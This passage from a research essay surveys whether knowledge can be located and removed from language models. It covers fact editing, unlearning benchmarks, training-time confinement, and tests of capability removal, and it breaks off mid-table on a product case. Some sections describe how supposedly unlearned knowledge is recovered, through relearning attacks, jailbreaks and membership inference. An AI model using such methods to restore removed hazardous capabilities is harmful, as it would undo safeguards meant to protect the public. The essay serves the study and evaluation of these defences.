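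Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. The indirect ones often shared part of the relevant structure. For the test sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", the model has to connect "themselves" to the patients and not to the couch. One influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun and a matching subject but no clause between them. In the 11 phenomena where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the relevant conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. Sharing words with the test sentences mattered less.

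These results are close to what we would expect from a general mechanism, since many sentences with different content but similar structure support the same ability. But that support can be fragile. The models lost the most accuracy on phenomena they had barely learned. On one phenomenon, involving the word "only", the original models scored 82%, but removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. Dai and colleagues treat such a loss as a sign that the ability depends on concentrated evidence. They acknowledge that influence functions may overlook groups of redundant sentences, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that the support is broad.

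A researcher could compute how much each training document influenced the ten neurons that matter on 40 chemistry prompts, and merge near-duplicate documents into groups. If the top of the list were copies of one laboratory manual, that would suggest a lookup, especially if different prompts depended on different pages. Textbooks and worked examples that matter for many of the prompts would suggest a general mechanism. She could then retrain the model without the top group and see whether it still develops the same function, in those neurons or elsewhere.

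Computing influence scores is feasible for a fairly large model. Chen and colleagues needed 384 GPU-hours to trace one induction head in a model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining is much harder to scale. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate their results on models roughly a hundredth of that size. For the largest models, a researcher would probably have to rely on influence scores without retraining to check them.

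## Does knowing where knowledge is stored help to remove it?

Several methods for editing facts and unlearning first look for the weights that hold a piece of knowledge, then change only those. But in two careful experiments, changing the weights where the knowledge seemed to be, or was known to be, worked no better than changing others. Both experiments judged success by the model's outputs. Location may matter more when someone tries to bring the knowledge back, and knowing the location clearly helps when developers choose it before training.

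### Editing facts in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cut that probability to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activity in a few neighboring MLP layers and measured the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that came back. If the probability rose to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5.

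Next, they rewrote the facts with ROME, an editing method that changes the output weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. For example, one edit changed the model's answer for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it, edits should work best in layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact.

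At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The last comparison is limited evidence because ROME worked almost perfectly in every tested layer except the final one, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But the result also held for three other editing methods and four other goals, where success varied more. One of those goals, erasing a fact, is close to unlearning. Across all these combinations, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

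Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the contributions of other layers, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Causal tracing might then correctly locate the fact and still be a poor guide to where to intervene. Researchers often check a localization by editing the units it identifies, but a successful edit is weak evidence that they found the right units if edits elsewhere would have worked too.

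### Unlearning in a known location

Causal tracing could also be wrong about where the facts are. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this possibility by choosing the location themselves. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

1. They trained each model on 90% of the questions, the retain set.
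2. They picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only the value weights of those neurons on the remaining questions, the forget set. Whatever the model learned from the forget set had to be in those weights.
3. They unlearned the forget set in two ways. One changed only the value weights that had learned it, and the other changed only those of a different random 10% of the neurons.

They did this with four unlearning methods and scored each result on two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). For one method on the 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.619 with the right neurons and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Five runs per setting might be too few to detect a small advantage, but the average gap on this measure was never more than 0.018.

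The result also held when Lee and colleagues targeted the outputs of the MLP layers instead of the final answers. They adjusted the weights until each layer's output resembled that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Adjusting the wrong neurons worked about as well as adjusting the right ones.

Existing localization methods did no better in a separate experiment on models trained in the usual way, where the true location was unknown. Unlearning with a random 10% of the neurons worked slightly better than unlearning with the 10% selected by any of three localization methods.

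These experiments show that changing any of many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer, but not that all of these changes remove the answer equally well. When the researchers changed only the wrong neurons, the right ones kept the weights they had learned from the forget set. Whatever those weights stored was still there, and the changed neurons were counteracting it. Measures based on the model's outputs can't distinguish this from real removal.

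*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same problem in ordinary models. It identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

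### A test with a known answer

Testing whether an unlearning method changes the right weights requires knowing which weights those are. Using a localization method as the reference is circular, because its own accuracy is also unverified. If two methods pick mostly the same neurons for a phone number, they may both be right, or they may both favor neurons that are active on any string of digits. If they pick different neurons, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the location before the model learns the data, as Lee and colleagues did, and as Chang and colleagues did with their planted sentences.

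Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, turned this idea into a public test. They continued training two partly trained open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. Text about a person could change only their group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

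The size of the sets was a compromise. A smaller set is a more precise target, but with 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough of the data to be useful.

The questions were about email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. For each type, the forget set covered 100 people whose data the model had memorized. The retain set always covered a different type, because some unlearning methods did badly when both sets had the same type. One of these methods, AlphaEdit, could not separate the two sets at all in that case, and stronger settings damaged both almost equally. The individual answers were in separate weights, so AlphaEdit was probably interfering with something they all share, such as the way the model responds to that kind of question.

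The test's main measure is localization precision. Each weight is scored by how much the unlearning method changed it. Precision is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside them. Suppose the method changed two weights inside by 5 and 1, and two weights outside by 3 and 0. The inside weight scores higher in three of the four pairs, so precision is 0.75. A value of 1 means the method changed every inside weight more than any outside weight. A value of 0.5 means the changes contain no information about where the data were stored.

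Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes, including whether a change reversed what the weight had learned about these people, and reported the highest precision for each method. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle", a simple method that they told which weights to change. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

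| Method | Localization precision | Forget-set answers still matched | Retain-set answers still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of matching tokens. AlphaEdit and MemFlex both use localization to decide where to make changes, yet their precision was no better than chance. It did not improve when the researchers counted only the parts of the network that each method could change. SimNPO, which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, did barely better. Precision was nearly the same for the other types of data and for the larger model. The oracle had high precision by design, since it could not change any other weights.

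The oracle also did less damage to the model's other knowledge. In the larger model, unlearning email addresses with SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by 28.8 points, while the oracle lowered it by 1.5.

### Bringing the data back

The researchers then checked whether the data were gone. They briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it up to 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their data leaked at least once. The retraining did not include the removed data, so a correct answer suggests that the model had kept it.

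For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left large parts of the forget set recoverable. SimNPO left less recoverable, and the oracle left the least. This is the main evidence that changing the right weights makes removal more durable.

The evidence is weaker for the numerical data. SimNPO resisted the retraining as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and license numbers, although its precision was close to 0.5. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, which the researchers could not explain. So imprecise changes can sometimes be as durable as precise ones, at least against this fairly simple attack. Email addresses are the most predictable of the four types, so some of the leaked addresses could be good guesses. Running the same prompts on a model that was never trained on these people's data would test this.

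The experiment also lacks a control. Besides changing the right weights, the oracle differed from the other methods in its training objective and in changing only a limited set of weights. Isolating the effect of location would require running the oracle's objective on an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues made that comparison but measured only outputs. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the data came back, but without the comparison. An experiment that combined the comparison with that test could settle whether the right location makes unlearning more durable.

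Even a clear result might not carry over to other kinds of knowledge. A driver's license number is close to a pure lookup, because nothing else in the training data helps to predict it and it doesn't help to predict anything else. Deleting it from a small set of weights barely affects the model's other abilities. Planning a chemical synthesis draws on arithmetic, general chemistry and the ability to follow a procedure. The model also needs these for harmless tasks, so there may be no set of weights that holds only the ability to plan a synthesis.

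### When memories share weights with general abilities

The same problem can affect memorized text, since reciting it depends partly on general mechanisms. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared two kinds of repeated text in a model with about 344 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In one version of the training data, 100 ordinary stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. Both versions also included 20,000 stories that appeared once.

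They then used two localization methods to find the neurons behind the repeated text and switched those neurons off. With both methods, this damaged the model's predictions on new stories more when the memorized text was natural than when it was random strings. One method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output, was highly effective at removing the random strings but much less effective at removing the natural stories. Removal may therefore look easier in studies that test it on random strings than it is for real documents.

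Ghosal and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They consider a two-layer linear network that has learned general features along k directions and then has to change its output on one repeated text by an amount Δ. The network could add a direction used only for this text, which someone could later delete without affecting anything else. Or it could spread the change over the k existing directions and one new one.

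Under certain conditions, training ends at the solution with the smallest norm. Because the norm depends on squares, spreading the change over several directions increases it less than putting the whole change in one. Suppose Δ is 2 and the network has three general directions, each with a strength of 0.1. Putting the whole change in a private direction adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm. Spreading it raises all four directions by 0.5 each, which adds 3 × (0.6² − 0.1²) + 0.5² = 1.3. The researchers prove that training under these conditions doesn't end at the private solution. In Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, a preference for small weights favors general mechanisms over lookups, but here a similar preference favors mixing the two.

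The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network is linear, that it has special starting weights, and that some shared solution fits all the training data. The theorem also rules out only complete separation, so a real model could still store much of a passage privately. The experiment is better evidence about real networks than the theorem, though it involved a small model and only two ways of removing text.

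If sharing makes removal harder, then models that share less should lose less during unlearning. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking, which steers biology text into a small reserved part of the network. The models differed in how much of their training used this masking, from none of the steps to all of them.

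As the percentage of masked training increased, the models' internal activity on biology articles differed more from their activity on other articles. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masked training. Activity on two groups of non-biology articles also diverged, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then made each model unlearn biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about which part of the network was reserved. When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, they compared how much the loss on other articles had risen. With two of the methods, the rise on other articles was about four times smaller in the least entangled models than in the model with ordinary training. With the third it was 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

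Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training method may have changed other properties of the models. Location is a likely one, because the method is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights. The less entangled models may also have had more localized knowledge, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of entanglement and localization. Still, it shows that a model's training can make later unlearning much less harmful, even if the people doing the unlearning don't know where the knowledge is.

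### Choosing the location during training

Developers can go further and delete the reserved weights. Maini and colleagues had already confined memorized image labels to chosen neurons with example-tied dropout. For language models, the approach began with gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. It reserves part of a network for a chosen kind of data and blocks some of that data's gradients, so that training on the data mainly changes the reserved part. After training, the developers delete that part.

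Ghosal and colleagues tried to make memorized text removable by strictly separating which neurons learned from which stories. Repeated stories could change only the "memorization" neurons, and all other stories could change only the "general" ones. The general neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse at predicting new ones. Deleting the memorization neurons made those predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. The general neurons had come to depend on the memorization neurons, which were active while they learned.

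The Memorization Sinks method divides a model's MLP neurons into shared neurons, which train on every text, and sinks. In the main experiment, 70% of the neurons are shared and 30% are sinks. Each text has an identification number that determines which 30% of the sinks are active when the model trains on it, and repeated copies of a text always use the same sinks.

The method relies on forgetting. When a model learns a passage, later training on other text partly erases it from the shared neurons, and the next copy restores it. A passage's sinks are inactive during most other training, so what they store lasts longer. Once the sinks can reproduce the passage, its loss is low, so further copies do little to store it in the shared neurons. The shared neurons keep what many texts have in common because other texts keep reinforcing it. They can't come to depend on any given sink because it is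 usually inactive.

After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks. In the children's-story model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss in a model that had not memorized them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on general web text, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. So some memorized content remained in the shared neurons in both experiments. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether an attacker could extract it.

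### How reserved weights absorb unlabeled text

Memorization Sinks deals with copies of particular texts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine a whole subject. They developed selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The model handled each article in one of three ways:

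| Article | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | active | reserved weights only |
| Labeled as not biology (10% of the rest) | set to zero | all the others |
| Unlabeled (90% of the rest) | active | all weights |

The setup in the second row helps prevent the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found, because the rest of the network regularly has to work without the reserved weights. At the end, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

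The third row shows a potential weakness. Any biology in the unlabeled articles, such as a passage on bacteria in an article about medicine, can change every weight in the model. Yet surprisingly little of this knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights, an effect the researchers call absorption. The labeled articles first make the reserved weights good at predicting biology. When the model then trains on an unlabeled passage about biology, those weights already contribute much of the prediction, so they also receive much of the update.

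Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in smaller models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If a data filter had missed the same 144 million tokens, the model would have learned from all of them. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

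The mechanism is only partly clear. As expected, the reserved weights changed more than the others, relative to their size, on Spanish text and less on English text. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which doesn't fit well with so little leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Speaking Spanish is a general ability, not a lookup, so the experiment shows that training can confine a general ability to a small part of a network. Spanish was probably easy to confine because it and English use many different tokens. An ability that overlaps more with the model's other abilities could be harder to separate.

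### Relearning biology

To test whether the Wikipedia model had really lost its knowledge of biology, the researchers trained it again on a mixture that was half biology. They counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia. They also tested models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They compared these methods with RMU, which is applied after training and disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set.

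| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

In this test, deleting the reserved weights was as durable as never training the model on the articles. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the biology in the original data. The quick recovery after RMU suggests that RMU left most of the knowledge in the weights.

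The masked model was slightly worse overall than the filtered ones, which could have slowed its relearning. So the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the point where they were about as good on general topics as the masked model. In the later steps, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. Masking was therefore at least roughly as durable as filtering, and far more durable than RMU. But RMU was the only unlearning method in the comparison, and others might have done better.

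### What it costs

The performance lost to the method is easiest to compare in terms of training compute. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance. A negative number means the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
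| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The masked model lost the most knowledge of biology and kept much more of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model. But its performance on general topics fell by the equivalent of about 5% of its training compute. The filtered models improved on those topics because their saved compute went to training on other articles.

Reserving weights could also let a developer offer two versions of a model, one with the sensitive knowledge for approved users and one without it for everyone else. But with the settings above, the full version was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a loss equivalent to 85% of its compute. Looser settings reduced that loss to 30%, but the deletion then removed less biology knowledge, with a loss of 88% instead of 99%.

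Both ways of confining knowledge require information before training starts. Memorization Sinks requires identifying copies of the same text. It still worked when 10% of the copies had the wrong identification number, but was much less effective at 50%. Selective gradient masking requires someone to anticipate which subject should be removed, and a good part of the relevant text must be labeled, though the labels can be imperfect.

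We also don't know how well these methods work in large models. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because models this small can't perform dangerous tasks. They expect that a user could restore some of the missing ability by putting the relevant information in the prompt. Data filtering has the same known weakness.

None of this helps much with a model that has already had ordinary training. If its developers discover that it can assist with a dangerous chemical procedure, they have no reserved weights to delete. They can look for the units responsible and try to remove the procedure there, but none of the existing methods tested in LACUNA was much better than chance at changing the right weights. If they had reserved weights for chemistry from the start, they could delete those weights, but the model would also lose most of its harmless chemistry knowledge.

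## How to test that a capability has been removed

A developer who reports that a model has lost a capability could mean four different things:

- The model no longer gives the output when someone asks for it in the usual way.
- No prompt of certain kinds, such as rewordings or translations, makes the model give the output.
- The weights no longer hold the information that the output depends on.
- The model is like one that never trained on the relevant material.

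If a model fails on a set of prompts, that is direct evidence about those prompts and weaker evidence about similar ones. It can't show that the information is gone from the weights, because researchers have recovered passages from unlearned models by altering prompts that no longer produced them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition for the claim about the weights. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer were 1949, the training text would contain a different date, and the trained weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the answer if this difference is gone afterwards:

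I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute mutual information for a large model, so researchers check whether an attacker can get the answer out after unlearning. A successful attack shows that the weights still held the answer, but an attack may also fail just because it was too weak.

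A model can score well above zero on questions about material it never trained on. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained without the data on a few invented authors gave the correct answers about them an average probability of 0.166. The model's own answers had a text overlap of 0.414 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because the answers share a lot of common wording. An unlearned model that scores zero on both measures therefore behaves differently from one that never trained on the data.

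Unlearned models also differ in other ways from models never trained on the removed data. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which tested 258 unlearned models, an attacker could identify examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect unlearning from a model's answers to unrelated prompts.

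How much such traces matter depends on the purpose of the removal. If a hospital deletes a patient's record from a model, a trace that reveals the deletion is a privacy leak. If a developer deletes a dangerous procedure, the trace does no harm as long as nobody can recover the procedure. But even a model identical to one never trained on the procedure might be unsafe if it can work out the procedure from general knowledge.

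### A list of cases or a whole domain

If the deleted content was a memorized lookup, such as a set of phone numbers, the researcher can list every case and test each one. She should use wordings and formats that the unlearning didn't use. Deeb and Roger, for example, trained a model to unlearn facts using plain sentences, then tested it with multiple-choice questions.

On a four-choice test, a model without the relevant knowledge should get about 25% right. A model that scores far below that may be reliably avoiding the right answer, which requires some information about which one it is. Or it may have stopped giving valid answers, so someone should read its outputs. Reading also catches paraphrases of the removed text, which a search for matching words can miss. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to catch such paraphrases.

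If the target was a general mechanism, any list of cases is only a sample of what it can handle, so a model could forget every hacking example in a forget set and still be able to hack. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) use a related distinction from earlier work between untraining, which removes the influence of a particular forget set, and unlearning, which removes a broader concept or behavior. They regard a common benchmark about invented authors as closer to untraining, and a benchmark about hazardous biology and hacking as unlearning.

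Testing whether a skill has been removed therefore requires cases the model has never seen, drawn from the whole domain, and a search for other routes to the same answers. The researcher must also separate the skill from the machinery it shares with other skills. *TULIP* (2026) describes moving activity from a model that knew a fact into one that had never learned it. Past a certain layer, the second model turned this activity into the right answer just as well. The steps after that layer are therefore general, and unlearning should leave them intact. If a model fails a test because it can no longer put any answer into words, it is damaged, and the failure doesn't show whether the skill is gone.

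### When 300 sums fail

Suppose a developer tries to remove addition from a model. A researcher draws 300 sums at random from the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the model gets all of them wrong. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

She can be 95% confident that the model solves fewer than about 1% of such sums. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sums.

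Of the 10,000 sums, exactly 100, or 1%, add a number to itself. A model that could still double every number but do no other addition would have about a 5% chance of failing all 300 random tests. Alternatively, the model might have a 1% chance of getting any given sum right. Someone who asked for the same sum 200 times would then have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of seeing the correct answer at least once, if the attempts were independent. For a task whose answers are easy to check, that person would have the capability.

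The bound also applies only to sums drawn in the same way as those tested. It doesn't cover three-digit numbers, numbers written as words, or questions like which month comes six months after August. The researcher needs a separate sample for each of these. If she tests six kinds of problem and wants to be 95% confident that all six bounds hold, she needs about 480 failures of each kind to keep every bound at 1%.

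Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find a narrow remnant. The researcher knows that Llama3-8B has neurons for equal numbers, certain digits and certain ranges of results, so she could deliberately test sums of each type. Failures on these sums wouldn't lower the bound, because she didn't draw them at random, but consistent successes would refute the claim that addition is gone.

The model may also be able to reach the answer by another route. If the developer has disabled the units that produce 95 directly after "36 + 59 =", the model might still write out 30 + 50 = 80 and 6 + 9 = 15, then add the results. It might count up from 59, write a short program, or look for the number that leaves 36 when 59 is subtracted from it. The researcher should let the model write out its reasoning and use any tools its users will have. She should also ask other questions in the same format, to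 check that the model still responds sensibly to a problem followed by an equals sign.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test checks whether an ability returns after brief retraining. The test is flawed if it uses the same facts for retraining and testing. For example, a model retrained on 100 deleted phone numbers may recite them afterward only because it learned them again.

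Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the supposedly removed facts into two unrelated groups. The attacker retrains the model on one group and tests it on the other. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the model the test answers. But it can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, which would also bring back any facts in the test group that were only hidden.

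They applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. Guessing inflates this rate. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, a model with no knowledge left would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38% (25/65).

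Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, later ran the same test on more methods. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions about hazardous knowledge, on which the model originally scored 65.6%:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2% | 66.8% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.9% |
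| Training on wrong answers | 26.2% | 52.2% |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 29.2% | 38.8% |

After unlearning, the four models look nearly the same. Their own method uses gradients to estimate which blocks of layers hold the most knowledge. It takes those blocks from a partly unlearned model, puts them into the original model, and continues the unlearning in those blocks only. This is meant to keep the other layers from learning to hide what the blocks still contain. Retraining then brought back much less knowledge, though still some.

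This kind of test needs two controls. The first is a model that never had the facts, to check whether the retraining itself teaches them. Deeb and Roger used random birth years for invented people, and a model that had never seen this data scored 31.2% on the test group even with the best settings.

The other control is a model that certainly still has the facts. The researchers trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth years, then made the model unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could therefore detect knowledge that was hidden but intact.

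A negative result is less informative. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss hidden facts if an unlearning method hides each one in a different part of the model, because revealing one fact would then not reveal the others.

The results may also depend on how the model learned the facts. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate for the invented birth years was below 35%, perhaps because facts added late in training are easier to erase. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments with planted facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is. But when Guo and colleagues used gradient ascent on the same kind of data, retraining raised accuracy from 23.5% to 87.2%, so planted facts are not always easy to erase.

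### Why a skill needs a different control

Splitting the cases into two groups doesn't work for addition, because a model can learn from some sums how to solve others. The small network that learned addition modulo 113, for example, solved nearly all the pairs it hadn't trained on. So if an unlearned model trains on 1,000 sums and then solves new ones, it may have recovered a hidden ability to add or learned to add from those 1,000. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, and they removed skill-based questions from their hazardous-knowledge set.

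A useful test for a skill is how fast the model relearns it compared with a model that never trained on it. Suppose a model that never trained on addition needs 20,000 practice sums to reach 90% accuracy on new ones. If the unlearned model needs only 500, it still had most of the skill, whereas needing 19,000 would mean it had little left. The experiments with selective gradient masking made this kind of comparison for biology.

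The two models should be equally good at learning in general. A badly damaged model learns everything slowly, which could be mistaken for successful removal. One check is to teach both models something new to them, such as an invented cipher. If the unlearned model is also slower to learn the cipher, its slowness in learning addition is not good evidence that the skill is gone.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to restore a class of images that a classifier had unlearned. They used no images, because retraining on labeled images of that class could simply teach it again. Instead, they fed random vectors to the classifier's last layer. They kept the classifier's labels for the vectors it classified confidently and labeled the ones it was least sure about as the forgotten class. Then they retrained only the last layer.

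Several unlearned classifiers recognized real images of the forgotten class again. But a classifier that has never seen a class can also have features that help identify it. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtracted the result for a classifier retrained without that class from each unlearned classifier's result. Only some unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than retraining did.

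For the largest language models, a counterpart never trained on the capability rarely exists, because making one means repeating the whole training run. A developer could substitute an early checkpoint or a smaller pair of models. Neither is an exact match, so only a large difference in relearning speed would be informative.

### Looking inside the unlearned model

Retraining is expensive, so it would be useful to predict from the weights whether knowledge will come back. TRIAGE, the evaluation framework of Ataee and Triantafillou, measures how much unlearning changed a model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight i, it computes

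Fᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

over a set of texts, before and after unlearning. The relative difference between the two lists of numbers is the internal change. The researchers measure it on text about the target, on related text whose content the model should keep, and on general text.

They retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to see how much hazardous knowledge would return. The versions fell into three groups:

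| Effect of unlearning | Internal change on target text | Internal change on general text | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (3 models) | at most 0.1% | below 1% | about 0 points |
| Mainly on the target and related text (5 models) | 6–8% | 0.2–2% | 6 to 30 points |
| Damage to the whole model (3 models) | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0 to 1 point |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between internal change on the target text and recovered accuracy was 0.65, so models that changed more tended to recover more. This is partly because three of the models had hardly changed and so had nothing to recover. Low recovery can therefore mean that the unlearning did nothing, that it wrecked the model, or that it worked. Ataee and Triantafillou write that their results don't make a large change "a certificate of durable removal". A change can come from suppressing or rerouting knowledge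 as well as from removing it.

The internal measure also did not predict damage to related knowledge. One method changed the model more than twice as much on related text as on the target, but lowered accuracy on related questions by only 6.6%. Across 12 methods, the internal and behavioral measures of how selectively unlearning affected its target were essentially uncorrelated.

Hong and colleagues test for particular content in the weights instead of overall change. They multiply vectors in the weights by the model's output weights, which turns each vector into a ranking of words. If the top words all concern one subject, the vector may be a trace of what the model knows about it. After unlearning, a researcher can check whether the vector has changed. Hong and colleagues ran this check on hundreds of concepts in two open models and found that unlearning barely changes the vectors.

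An unchanged vector is good evidence that the knowledge has not been removed, especially if ablating that vector in the original model removes the knowledge. Finding that the vector has changed is weaker evidence of removal, because the same content may also exist elsewhere. The method also works better for facts than for procedures. The top words for an arithmetic neuron might be the numbers from 150 to 180, and a researcher could not tell from these whether the model can subtract.

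A third approach patches activity from one model into another. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model, the unlearned one, and one that never trained on the forget set. They run all three on the same question. At each layer, they patch activity from the never-trained model into the original and record the drop R in the log-probability of the right answer. They then do the same with the unlearned model to get a drop U. With negative values of U counted as zero, the score is

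depth = Σ min(U, R) / Σ R

summed over the layers where R is large enough to matter. Suppose R is 2 at one layer and 4 at another, and U is 0.5 and 3. The depth is then 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58. A score of 0 means that the original model can still read the answer from the unlearned model's activity, and 1 means that it can do so no better than with the never-trained model.

The score was validated on 30 small models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. Given one model from each group, it ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 72% for a common measure of text overlap.

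The patching score depends on what the model computes for the tested questions, but the weights can hold information that those questions don't activate. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers find little in the activations of models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the information. The patching score could miss such information too.

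### Hacking without the hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published a rare comparison for a real product. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. To limit misuse, the company left cyberattack-related material out of the additional training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how three versions did on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

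| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
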